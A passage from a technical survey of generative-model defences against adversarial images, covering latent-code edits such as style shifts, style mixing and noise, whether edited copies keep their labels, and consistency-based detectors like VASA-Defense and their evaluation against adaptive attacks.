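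$$-\eta\,\sigma_{\text{style}} \;\le\; \gamma \;\le\; \eta\,\sigma_{\text{style}},$$

with $\eta = 25\%$ by default. Their experiments use 1,000 copies per image, usually along one axis. A wider range gives more visible edits but also makes the copies of clean images disagree more often.

The paper calls $\sigma_{\text{style}}$ a variance, though a standard deviation would make more sense. Suppose the style is head angle and the labels have a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A quarter of that is 2.5 degrees, a slight turn. The variance is 100, and a quarter of it would allow turns of 25 degrees.

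The right scale also depends on how the defender found the axis. Averaging differences gives the change in code per unit of label, so $\gamma$ is in label units and the spread of the labels is a natural scale for it. Logistic regression gives a vector whose length depends on how sharply the two groups separate. The defender should rescale that vector before choosing $\gamma$, because otherwise the same percentage could produce a faint edit for one attribute and a drastic one for another.

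Suppose $\sigma_{\text{style}} = 2$ in the worked example. Then $\gamma$ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and its two end values give the codes $(0.7, 0.1, -0.2)$ and $(1.3, 0.9, -0.2)$. All 1,000 copies come from codes on the straight line between these two. Neighbouring values of $\gamma$ are 0.001 apart on average, so neighbouring copies are almost identical and the classifier will nearly always give them the same label. The 1,000 copies therefore provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would.

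Axes vary a great deal in how far the code can move along them before the picture deteriorates. In GANSpace, the first ten or so components work within about two standard deviations of the starting point, while face roundness can move by 20. If the spread in VASA is a standard deviation, its default of a quarter of the spread looks cautious by comparison. NaTra limits the change to each number in the code, initially to 0.03, and then adapts the limit to each training image.

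### Replacing part of the code with style mixing

Style mixing needs no axis at all. The program draws a random $z$, passes it through the mapping network to get a code $w_r$, and inserts $w_r$ at some layers while keeping the recovered code at the others. Chai and colleagues write this as $\hat{w} = \mathrm{mix}(w^*, w_r)$. With their layer groups, a generator for 1024 × 1024 faces receives these codes:

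| Layers | Resolutions | Reconstruction | Coarse mixing | Fine mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 | $w^*$ | $w_r$ | $w^*$ |
| 5–10 | 16 × 16 to 64 × 64 | $w^*$ | $w^*$ | $w^*$ |
| 11–18 | 128 × 128 to 1024 × 1024 | $w^*$ | $w^*$ | $w_r$ |

Fine mixing replaces eight of the 18 vectors in a W+ code, or 4,096 of its 9,216 numbers. Generators for smaller images have fewer fine layers. The car generator has six and the cat generator has four.

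Coarse mixing changes the subject's pose, size and shape, while fine mixing mainly changes its colours. This fits the measurements by Shen and colleagues, in which shifts at layers 9–18 hardly affected any of the five attributes. Coarse mixing replaces the layers that most affect gender and eyeglasses, so the copy may show a different person.

StyleGAN copes with such mixtures because it is trained on them. During training, Karras and colleagues generated 90% of images from two random codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer, to stop the generator from relying on neighbouring layers having matching styles. On test images that each combined two codes, the FID was 5.11, against 8.22 for a generator trained without mixing. With four codes per image, the scores were 9.03 and 17.41, so mixing during training helps, but quality still falls as the number of switches rises.

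Coarse mixing and fine mixing each need only one switch between codes, as in StyleGAN's training. A code recovered by searching W+ may still cause problems, because both codes in training came from the mapping network.

A gradual version of mixing shows how it differs from a shift. Give each layer a weight $t_l$ between 0 and 1 and set

$$\hat{w}_l = (1-t_l)\,w^*_l + t_l\,w_r.$$

With $t_l = 0.1$ at the fine layers, the code moves a tenth of the way towards the random image. Style mixing allows only weights of 0 and 1, so each layer comes entirely from one image or the other. Chai and colleagues describe this as a jump to a corner of a hypercube. In their examples, style mixing changed the picture more than Gaussian noise or steps along principal components.

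Style mixing could have an advantage when the input is an attacked image. If the attack has added an error $e$ to the recovered code, shifting the code along a style axis gives $w^* + e + \gamma a$, which keeps the whole error. Mixing removes the error at every layer where it replaces the code. If small perturbations mostly affect the fine codes, as Serez and colleagues argue, fine mixing would discard the part of the code most likely to contain them. Each mixed copy also uses a new random code, so the copies differ in many ways and do not all lie on one line.

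Style mixing gives a defender less control than style axes do. A defender can choose an axis for smiling and take a small step along it, but with mixing, the new colours or pose come from a random image.

### Adding Gaussian noise around the code

Chai and colleagues also tried the crudest edit, which adds a random number to every entry of the code:

$$\hat{w} \sim \mathcal{N}(w^*, \sigma I).$$

With $\sigma = 0$ the result is the plain reconstruction, and with a very large $\sigma$ it is a random image mostly unrelated to the input. They added the noise to either the coarse or the fine layers and chose $\sigma$ by accuracy on validation images. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.3 for faces, but for cars they went up to 0.7 at the fine layers and 2.0 at the coarse layers, so a value that suits one generator may not work for another.

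Unlike a shift, noise can move a code far without greatly changing the smile or any other particular attribute, because the code has so many dimensions. The four coarse layers together take 2,048 numbers. If each changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, the new code lies about $0.1 \times \sqrt{2048} \approx 4.5$ units from the old one, but it typically moves only 0.1 along any single axis chosen in advance.

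Most of this movement also has little effect on the image. Härkönen and colleagues found that 412 of the face generator's 512 directions make only small adjustments. Because noise treats all directions alike, on average about 80% of the squared distance it moves the code is in those 412. Codes from the mapping network vary little in these directions, so noise strong enough to produce a visible edit may push the code outside the range that the generator handles well.

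Chai and colleagues' third kind of edit avoids this by using only the 20 largest principal components. For each copy the program picks one component $v_d$ at random and moves along it:

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \beta\,\lambda_d\,v_d,$$

where $\beta$ is a random number from a fixed range and $\lambda_d$ adjusts the step to the component's spread. They call $\lambda_d$ an eigenvalue, which in PCA is normally a variance, and this raises the same question as VASA's $\sigma_{\text{style}}$. For a component with a standard deviation of 3, the variance is 9, so $\beta = 1$ would move the code by three standard deviations, beyond the range in which the largest GANSpace components give realistic faces. Because the component changes from copy to copy, the edits spread over 20 axes where VASA normally uses one. Nobody selects these axes for being harmless, though, and in the face generator they include the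 one for gender.

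## Whether an edited copy keeps its label

*Label preservation* depends on the classifier's task as well as the picture. Adding a smile to a portrait does not change who the person is, so the label stays correct if the classifier identifies people, but it can become wrong if the classifier detects smiles.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, give a formal definition. Their training method, AdvMix, replaces part of an image's latent code with styles that mislead the classifier. They divide the code into a part $z_\parallel$ that matters for the task and a part $z_\perp$ that does not:

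$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel).$$

An edit that changes only $z_\perp$ preserves the label. A smile belongs to $z_\perp$ when the task is to identify the person and to $z_\parallel$ when the task is to detect smiles.

The definition gives no way to find the two parts. Gowal and colleagues admit that such a division is rarely available, because we don't always know which variations should affect the label. In their face experiments they assume, without testing it, that the styles at resolutions of 128 × 128 and above are irrelevant to the label. AdvMix then searches those styles for the ones that the classifier gets most wrong. If changing some style does change the correct label, the search will tend to find it, because the classifier is then likely to disagree with the original label.

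Whether the label changes also depends on the size of the edit. Shen and colleagues assume that an attribute switches when the latent code crosses a flat boundary. If a face lies at signed distance $d$ from the smile boundary, a shift of $\gamma$ perpendicular to the boundary moves it to $d+\gamma$, and the label changes only if $d$ and $d+\gamma$ have opposite signs. A small shift may therefore change the label of a faint smile but not of a broad grin.

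Suppose that these distances follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the boundary, and that $\gamma$ varies evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. This is VASA's default range if its "variance" means a standard deviation. About 20% of faces are then close enough to the boundary for some of their copies to change label, and about 5% of all copies do. With a range from −1 to 1, the share of copies that change label rises to 18%. People would disagree about many of these half-smiles, so the true rate is hard to determine.

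In face recognition, an edit can change the nose, jaw and eyes a little at a time until the face looks like someone else's, which is known as *identity drift*. The task has no single labelled boundary for the edit to avoid.

### Entangled attributes

A generator learns from its training photographs which attributes go together. In CelebA-HQ, gender, age and eyeglasses are strongly correlated, partly because older men wear glasses more often, and Shen and colleagues found nearly the same correlations in the faces that a Progressive GAN generated. Moving along an axis found in such a generator may therefore change several of these attributes at once, which is called *entanglement*.

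Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, measured entanglement in two ways. One is the cosine similarity between two axes, which is 0 when they are perpendicular. The other is the correlation between two attribute scores across 500,000 generated faces. Their later work adds a more direct test: edit 2,000 generated faces along one axis, score them again with a trained attribute network, and see which scores have changed. Making faces older had these average effects:

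| Generator | Age | Gender (towards male) | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| StyleGAN, codes in W | +0.54 | +0.03 | +0.20 |

StyleGAN nearly removes the effect on gender but adds glasses more often. If most glasses scores are close to 0 or 1, a rise of 0.20 means roughly one face in five gained glasses. These edits are large, so the smaller shifts in VASA should have weaker side effects.

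Cosine similarity would not have predicted the extra glasses, because the axes for age and eyeglasses are almost perpendicular in W. Side effects can also be asymmetric. In the Progressive GAN, ageing a face hardly affects its glasses, but adding glasses makes it look considerably older, so a defender has to test each axis separately.

Which side effects matter also depends on the task. The extra glasses would ruin the copies for a glasses detector but might do little harm to a smile detector. For work on identity, *An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications* (2020) used an eyeglasses axis with its gender component projected out, to help avoid unwanted changes to the person. Scoring the attributes again cannot confirm that this is enough, because the network used by Shen and colleagues scores only five attributes and would not detect a change such as a narrower nose.

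### Which layers are safe to edit?

To protect identity, Chai and colleagues avoid editing the middle layers, but they found that edits to the coarse layers can also change a face's identity, even though they keep its colours. Coarse mixing preserved a cat's identity better when they centred the photograph on its face rather than its body.

That leaves the fine layers, which mainly control colour and so are a poor choice when the label is a colour. Chai and colleagues averaged a classifier's outputs over each original photograph and its fine-mixed copies, some with small shifts of colour and position. Accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points for black hair, 0.13 for brown hair and 0.09 for grey hair. They attribute these drops to the colour changes.

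These losses are small, about eight, four and three of the 2,824 test faces, and there are exceptions to the pattern. Accuracy rose by 0.07 points for blond hair and by 1.30 points for lipstick, which is also partly a matter of colour and had the largest gain among the 40 attributes. Averaged accuracy tests label preservation only indirectly, because the average includes the original photograph, which can outweigh copies with the wrong hair colour. Training offers less protection against such copies, because each copy has its own label. When Chai and colleagues trained on fine-mixed copies, the classifiers for black and brown hair got worse.

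The best layers to mix also differed between the other tasks. Fine mixing worked best for telling SUVs, sedans and cabs apart, where paint colour is irrelevant. Coarse mixing worked best for distinguishing 12 cat breeds, perhaps because coat colour helps identify a breed.

On CIFAR-10 they mixed only the last two of the generator's eight layers and took the replacement code from the image's predicted class, but they suspected that these layers were still too closely tied to the class. Under attack, the predicted class may be one the attacker chose, and mixing in its style could make the copies match the false label.

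### Did VASA measure identity drift?

In presenting VASA, Wang and colleagues object that AdvMix gives no control over individual attributes. They argue that when AdvMix changes a face's expression, it also changes the identity. VASA moves along an axis chosen for one attribute, and they expect everything else to stay the same.

They give no measurements to support the objection. It does not fit AdvMix very well, because Gowal and colleagues replace only fine styles, and shifts in those layers hardly affected smiling in tests by Shen and colleagues. The objection is stronger against coarse mixing, where Chai and colleagues saw identities change. VASA lets the defender choose an attribute by name, but the axis for that attribute can still be entangled with others.

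In their evaluation of VASA, Wang and colleagues show examples of edited faces and report how often the classifier gives a copy the same label as its original. For clean images, this consistency is close to 100%, and it falls as the range of the shift grows. They do not measure identity drift separately, either by asking people whether the copies show the same person or by comparing the faces with a separate recognition network.

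High consistency is some evidence against severe identity drift, but the classifier can only choose from a fixed list of people. If a copy of person 0 drifts towards someone who is not on the list, person 0 may still be the closest match. The fall in consistency at wider ranges is also ambiguous, because it could come from identity drift, flaws in the generated images or a classifier that handles unusual expressions badly.

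### The circular test in NaTra

NaTra trains a classifier on edited copies, so it needs copies whose labels are right. Wang and colleagues define a valid transformation as one that leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged:

$$C(G(\hat{w})) = C(G(w^*)).$$

They then build the training set from copies that satisfy the opposite condition,

$$C(G(\hat{w})) \neq C(G(w^*)),$$

and give each copy the original label $y$. Read literally, no copy can meet both conditions, so the training set contains only transformations that the definition calls invalid.

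On a more charitable reading, the first condition refers to an ideal classifier and the second to the one in training, a distinction Gowal and colleagues make explicitly. The training set would then contain copies that the ideal classifier labels correctly and the current one gets wrong, which are the copies worth learning from. But nobody has the ideal classifier, so NaTra still needs other evidence that the true label has not changed. It relies on choosing directions that are irrelevant to the task and keeping the edits small.

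The prediction alone cannot supply that evidence:

| Prediction on the copy | True label unchanged | True label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Correct but already easy | Label change that the classifier missed |
| Different | Classifier error, useful for training | Real label change, harmful if the old label stays |

NaTra selects from the bottom row and treats every copy there as a classifier error. It also enlarges the permitted edit for each image until the classifier gets the copy wrong or the edit reaches a cap. A good classifier may not change its answer until the picture really has changed class.

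A further step, *label smoothing*, limits the damage somewhat. NaTra replaces the label with

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha u,$$

where $u$ is a random set of class probabilities and $\alpha$ grows with the size of the edit. Larger edits thus get less certain labels. With $\alpha = 0.1$, however, the original label keeps at least 90% of the weight even if the copy now shows someone else, and the remainder goes to classes at random.

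Wang and colleagues' edits include facial expression, and one of their classification tasks is detecting smiles, but they do not list which edits they left out for the smile classifier.

### A worked example

Take a clean image and suppose that 3% of its copies really change label and that the classifier notices all of these changes. Suppose it also mislabels another 2% of the copies, whose true labels have not changed. The expected consistency is

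$$100\% - 3\% - 2\% = 95\%.$$

A detector that requires 97% consistency would usually reject this image, even though nobody has attacked it. Making more copies makes rejection more likely, because the measured consistency tends to get closer to 95%. If the defence draws each copy independently, the image passes about 36% of the time with 20 copies, 12% with 200 and roughly 0.1% with 1,000.

Eliminating the classifier's 2% of errors would raise the expected consistency to 97%, right at the threshold, so the image would still fail about half the time. Only smaller edits, a cleaner axis or a lower threshold can reduce the remaining 3%.

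The same numbers are much worse for training. If the program picks copies at random and keeps the original label, 3% of the labels are wrong. If it picks only copies whose prediction has changed, as NaTra does, 60% are wrong. That share would grow as training succeeds, because the classifier's own errors would disappear while the real label changes remained.

### Ways to check the labels

The most direct way to check whether an edited copy keeps its label is to ask people. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five programs that alter images to make classifiers fail. Some edit latent codes, and all assume that their edits keep the original label, much as NaTra does.

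Riccio and Tonella used 220 human assessors and two automatic validators to judge whether generated images were valid. The validators use variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and reject images that they rebuild poorly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, but the accepted images did not always keep their expected labels. They matched the human judgements of validity with 78% accuracy.

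An image counts as *valid* in that study if a person can confidently give it some label from the task. A handwritten 4 edited into a clear 9 is therefore valid, even though its label is now wrong. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) leaves out automatic validators for this reason. Its 364 participants saw images that a classifier had misclassified, the kind that NaTra also selects, and either chose the class themselves or marked the image as invalid. Two people assessed each image.

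A more recent study, *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025), generates training pictures of animals and other concepts that a model confuses. Three annotators looked for a distinguishing feature of the intended class in 100 image–feature pairs from synthetic images and 100 from real photographs. They found it in 83.97% of the synthetic pairs and 92.51% of the real ones. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 for synthetic images and 0.87 for real ones (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

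The real photographs serve as a baseline, since even they did not always show the expected feature. The gap of 8.5 points suggests that generation loses some information, though with 100 pairs of each kind, much of the gap could be chance. The generated pictures came from a text-to-image model, so the figures do not apply directly to edited copies from a GAN. A missing feature also does not always mean that the label is wrong.

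Making 200 copies of each of 5,000 faces produces a million images, too many for people to check. A random sample of roughly 1,100 copies is enough to estimate an overall error rate of about 3% to within one percentage point. Identity is harder to judge than a digit because an assessor who does not know the person has to compare two faces.

A second, independent classifier can check all the copies with little compute. In the worked example, three of the five selected copies have changed labels, and the other two kept their labels but were misclassified. If the second classifier catches 90% of the changed labels and wrongly rejects 5% of the good copies, the share of wrong labels among the remaining copies falls from 60% to about 14%. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both were trained on the same photographs, the second may reject the difficult copies that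 the first should be trained on.

For identity, a defender can use *face-embedding distance*, the distance between a recognition network's vectors for two faces. It shows gradual drift and works even if the person isn't one of the classifier's classes. Comparing the original with both the reconstruction and the edited copy helps separate drift caused by the edit from a mismatch already present in the reconstruction.

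After an edit such as turning the head, some of the apparent drift may come from the recognition network reacting to the pose itself. Comparing real photographs of the same people in both poses would show how much. The check is more reliable on clean training images than on incoming ones, because an attack on the classifier may also distort the original image's vector.

Another approach avoids the check by leaving the labelled part of the image unchanged. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) does this for segmentation, where every pixel has its own label. A mask marks the pixels to preserve, and only those keep a label. The method generates new surroundings, restores the exact original colours of the preserved pixels, and leaves the generated pixels out of the training loss so that none of them can carry a wrong label. The same idea could be used to train a face classifier by changing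 only the background, but the classifier would learn nothing about new expressions or poses. It would not work for a detector, because restoring the original pixels would also restore the attacker's perturbation.

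## Detecting attacked images by disagreement among copies

Some copies of a clean image get a different label from the original, either because the edit changed the correct label or because the classifier made a mistake. A detector that treated every disagreement as a sign of attack would reject many clean images. VASA-Defense, the detector Wang and colleagues built around VASA, therefore starts by measuring how much disagreement clean images produce.

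### From copies to a decision

For an image $x$ with edited copies $x_1, \ldots, x_V$, the consistency is

$$\text{Consistency}(x) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = C(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. The detector compares each copy with the label that the classifier gave the input, because it does not know the true label. Wang and colleagues found average values of almost 100% for clean images and below 20% for attacked ones.

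Setting up the detector requires a collection of clean images but no attacked ones:

1. Make $V$ copies of each clean image and compute its consistency.
2. Choose the share $\rho$ of clean images that the detector should accept.
3. Sort the clean images by consistency and set the threshold $\tau$ so that the top $\rho$ pass.
4. Reject any new image whose consistency falls below $\tau$.

The threshold does not depend on examples of attacks, so the defender does not have to guess which attack to expect. The classifier that labels the copies can be a different network from the one being protected.

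Suppose a defender makes 200 copies of each of 2,000 clean faces and wants to accept 99.3% of the faces. The 14 faces with the lowest consistency may then fail. If the next lowest face has 180 matching copies, the threshold is 180/200, or 90%. Three new photographs arrive:

| Photograph | Predicted label | Matching copies | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, evenly lit | Person 0 | 197 of 200 | 98.5% | Accept |
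| Attacked | Person 2 | 24 of 200 | 12% | Reject |
| Clean, half in shadow | Person 5 | 174 of 200 | 87% | Reject (false alarm) |

The detector ignores which labels the other 176 copies of the attacked photograph receive. They may all receive the label person 0, which would be a clue to the right answer, or their labels may be spread over many people.

The number of clean images limits how low a false-alarm rate the defender can promise. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a rule that shows the limit. For $n$ clean images and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, compute

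$$k = \big\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \big\rceil,$$

rank the clean images from most to least consistent, and use the consistency of image $k$ as the threshold. A new clean image then falls below it with probability at most $\alpha$, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

Wang and colleagues set their thresholds with 2,000 clean images. For a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the rule gives $k = 1{,}987$, which works. For 0.01%, a rate they quote for some results, it gives $k = 2{,}001$, which is too high because there are only 2,000 images. They would need at least 9,999 clean images to guarantee that rate.

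Yun and colleagues found that a threshold set on the original images could reject too many clean ones after a severe change in cameras or lighting. Recalibrating their detector on clean images from the new source brought the false-alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, close to the 5% target.

### Training a detector on the vector of agreements

The threshold uses only the number of matching copies. A second version of VASA-Defense keeps the individual results in a *consistency vector* $\mathbf{v}_x = (v_1, \ldots, v_V)$, where $v_i$ is 1 if copy $i$ has the same label as the input and 0 otherwise. For every class $k$ that the classifier can predict, a small network $h_k$ learns to separate the clean images with that label from the attacked ones:

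$$\min_{h_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{attacked},\, C(x)=k}\big[L(h_k(\mathbf{v}_x), 0)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{clean},\, C(x)=k}\big[L(h_k(\mathbf{v}_x), 1)\big].$$

The published formula takes both averages over the same set of images, which would train the network to output both 0 and 1 for the same input. The version here follows the surrounding text, which describes one set of clean images and one of attacked images.

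Each network begins with two convolutional layers, which detect patterns among neighbouring entries, so the order of the copies matters. If the copies run from the least to the most smiling, the vector shows where along the style axis the label changes. A network might then learn that clean faces change label only at the extremes. But VASA draws the strength of each edit at random, and Wang and colleagues do not mention sorting the copies. In random order, the vector contains no more information about the image than the count does.

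Unlike the threshold, this version needs attacked images for training and a separate network for each class. Training a network per class is easy for ten digits but cumbersome for a classifier that recognizes thousands of people.

To prepare for attackers who know about the detector, Wang and colleagues also train these networks on images attacked to get past them. This adversarial training applies to the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged.

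### Results when the attacker does not know about the copies

Wang and colleagues tested VASA-Defense on MNIST digits, on cats and cars from LSUN (a large collection of photographs sorted by category), and on FFHQ faces. For each data set they used 5,000 clean images and 5,000 successful attacks. Without a defence, the classifiers were 99.4% accurate on clean digits, 98.2% on the LSUN images and 94.7% on faces.

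The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the undefended classifiers every time. The detector caught 99.6% of these attacks on MNIST while accepting 99.9% of clean digits. On faces, it caught 92% and accepted 99.3% of clean images. It also caught over 90% of the other attacks on faces and nearly all of them on digits. Results for cats and cars were similar to those for faces.

The choice of threshold made little difference on faces. Even with the threshold close to the lowest consistency of any clean face, the detector caught 90% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks, so most attacked faces were less consistent than nearly every clean one. The rest, several hundred out of 5,000, kept their false label about as reliably as some clean faces kept their true label.

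The paper gives the false-alarm rate for faces as 0.07%, but accepting 99.3% of clean faces means rejecting 0.7%. That is 35 of the 5,000 clean test faces, rather than three or four. A separate comparison with adversarial training lists VASA-Defense's accuracy on clean faces as 90.92%. If that figure is also the share accepted, the false-alarm rate there was about 9%. The paper does not explain the difference between 99.3% and 90.92%.

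Wang and colleagues also compared VASA-Defense with two earlier defences. MagNet rebuilds an image with an autoencoder (a network that compresses and restores it) and looks at the reconstruction error, while Defense-GAN classifies the closest image that its generator can make. The table gives the accuracy in percent under each attack:

| Defence | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, DeepFool | Faces, FGSM | Faces, Carlini–Wagner | Faces, DeepFool |
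|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 0 | 19.1 | 25.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| MagNet | 74.6 | 19.6 | 49.4 | 59.2 | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| Defense-GAN | 83.2 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 32.1 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| VASA-Defense | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 92.9 | 93.8 |

The FGSM attack on MNIST was weak, so a perfect score against it is little evidence of how well the detector would handle a stronger one. The undefended classifier still labelled 91.2% of the attacked digits correctly, more than it did with Defense-GAN or MagNet in place. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.005, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps, while Lin and colleagues had tested their defence on MNIST against changes up to 60 times as large.

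The rows also appear to measure different things. The paper labels them all as classifier accuracy, but the VASA-Defense figures for Carlini–Wagner nearly match the detection rates in its text. If they are detection rates, VASA-Defense succeeds whenever it rejects an attacked image, while Defense-GAN has the harder task of returning the right label. Lin and colleagues measured 96% for Defense-GAN on MNIST under Carlini–Wagner, against 80.1% here, so the size of VASA-Defense's lead depends partly on how well Defense-GAN was set up.

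Some of the attacks may be unusually easy to undo. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool minimize the change to the image, so the attacked image tends to lie just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a small alteration can push it back. Another attack had an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, which is less than a tenth of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over the three million values of a full-size portrait. An attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels, but copying the face through a 512-number code is likely to erase much of that change too.

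The detector carried over from one attack to another. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold using FGSM examples and then tested it on PGD. Detection fell from 99% to 95% on digits and from 90% to almost 85% on faces. A classifier trained on the same FGSM examples gained almost no protection against PGD.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Half of the images in these tests were attacks, but most real systems would see far fewer. Let $\pi$ be the share of incoming images that are attacked, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The probability that a rejected image really is an attack is

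$$P(\text{attacked} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the test on faces, $\pi = 0.5$, $d = 0.92$ and $f = 0.007$, so more than 99% of the rejected images are attacks. Now suppose that only 10 of 10,000 incoming faces are attacked. The detector catches about 9 of them, and the false-alarm rate determines how hard they are to find among the rejected images:

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of rejected images that are attacks |
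|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07%, as printed | 9 | 7 | 57% |
| 0.7%, from the 99.3% accepted | 9 | 70 | 12% |
| 9%, from the comparison with adversarial training | 9 | 907 | 1% |

The misplaced decimal point therefore considerably changes how useful the detector is in practice. At the printed rate, a person checking the rejected photographs would find an attack in more than half of them, but at 0.7%, about seven in eight would be clean.

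Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. A border checkpoint that rejects 79 people out of 10,000 can send them to an officer. An automatic service that locks an account after each rejection would lock out 70 innocent users to stop 9 attackers.

Wang and colleagues suggest classifying the reconstruction of a rejected image, and report that this gives the right label for nearly all the clean images rejected by mistake. But the system cannot tell which rejected images are clean, so it would also have to classify the reconstructions of attacked images and rely on them to restore the correct labels.

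### How far to shift and how many copies to make

When Wang and colleagues cut the limit on each shift from the default 25% of the style's spread to 10%, VASA-Defense still detected more than 85% of the attacked images and accepted more than 99% of the clean ones for every type of image and attack tested. Wider limits lowered the consistency of both clean and attacked images.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove an inequality that helps explain which clean images fail. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let $M(x)$ be the gap between the two highest scores for the original, and let $\Delta$ list how much each class's score changes in the copy. The copy can get a different label only if

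$$M(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

A rival class can overtake the winner only if their scores change by a total of at least $M(x)$. The sizes of two changes add up to at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the right-hand side.

A larger edit usually produces a larger $\Delta$, so it can change the labels of more clean images. Many of the false alarms are likely to involve faces that the classifier recognised by only a narrow margin, because their labels change most easily. The inequality also applies to attacked images, so an attack that makes the wrong class win by a wide margin should be harder to detect than one that barely succeeds.

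Detection above 85% at the 10% limit on shifts suggests that copying alone, without the edits, removes the false label from most attacked images. As the limit shrinks towards zero, every copy approaches the plain reconstruction. If the reconstruction of an attacked face still had the false label, most slightly edited copies would keep it too, and detection would fall sharply. Comparing each input with its unedited reconstruction would show how much the edits add.

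On faces, 200 copies instead of the usual 1,000 were enough to catch at least 90% of attacked images, averaged over several attacks. All the copies lie along one style axis, so adding more only gives a more precise estimate of how much of the sampled range keeps the input's label. If the shifts are random and independent, the standard error of that estimate is at most 3.5 percentage points with 200 copies and 1.6 with 1,000.

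Edits along a second axis, such as head angle, would test something that 800 more levels of smile between the same two extremes would not. Wang and colleagues used only one axis for simplicity and found that it performed well.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector tries to produce an image that fools the classifier and still passes the consistency test. On MNIST, VASA-Defense caught more than 98% of such images while rejecting fewer than 10% of the clean ones. On faces, it caught over 80% while rejecting under 20% of the clean ones. If 10 of 10,000 face images were attacks, a detector with rates of exactly 80% and 20% would catch 8 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

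These figures come from the trained networks, some of which had informed attacks in their training data. The comparison left out the threshold set from clean images, which gave the much lower false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so a defender cannot assume that one detector offers both that low rate and the resistance to informed attackers.

In a second test on faces, Wang and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack that averages over the defence's random choices. At the same perturbation budget, it succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with about 99% against an undefended classifier. The attack also needed four times as much memory. Detection improved as the number of copies increased.

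Wang and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to randomness. The noise inputs vary the generated image, and random shifts change the code. Because the generator turns these changes into pixels in a complicated, non-linear way, Wang and colleagues expect an attacker to have trouble following the gradient back to the original image. They propose going further by training many versions of VASA and picking one at random for each device, session or image.

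Other research casts doubt on this explanation. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) makes several randomised defences deterministic and finds that they are no less robust. It concludes that their robustness comes from other parts of the design, and that randomness can make a defence worse.

The improvement from using more copies also fits poorly with the randomness argument. Wang and colleagues say that more copies introduce more uncertainty. Each copy is random, but the detector uses their average, which varies less as the number of copies grows. If extra copies make the detector stronger, the likelier reason is that they make its measurement more precise.

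The attacks may also not have worked properly. Consistency is a count of hard votes, and a very slight change to one pixel usually leaves every copy's label the same, so the count's gradient is zero. Gradients would also have to pass through the 700 steps of latent fine-tuning between the input and the copies. A gradient-based attack can fail in these conditions even when the defence has a serious weakness. The paper does not explain how its attacks obtained useful gradients through the votes and the fine-tuning.

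*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends repeating an attack with the random choices fixed. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Wang and colleagues report no such check, but they acknowledge that, without a proof, they cannot rule out future attacks that get past VASA.

A theorem offers another way to judge claims about detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector which withstands attacks up to distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks up to $\epsilon/2$. The argument goes like this:

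- Take a clean image $x$ that the detector handles correctly. It accepts $x$ with the right label, and for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ it either gives the right label or rejects the image.
- An attacker changes $x$ into $x'$, at a distance of at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $x'$, use its label. Otherwise, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that it accepts.
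- The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label is correct.

Nobody could carry out this search in practice, so the theorem does not produce a usable classifier. But it can help researchers judge whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible, because they know much more about how robust classifiers can be than about how robust detectors can be. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

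By this test, the claims for VASA-Defense are believable but modest. If the adaptive tests used the paper's default $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01, the theorem implies that a classifier exists that withstands changes of 0.005. At that budget, the undefended MNIST classifier kept 91.2% accuracy against FGSM. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks of ordinary strength.

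### Consistency detectors that need no generator

VASA takes days to train and then has to run a search for every image. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 check for disagreement without generating any images.

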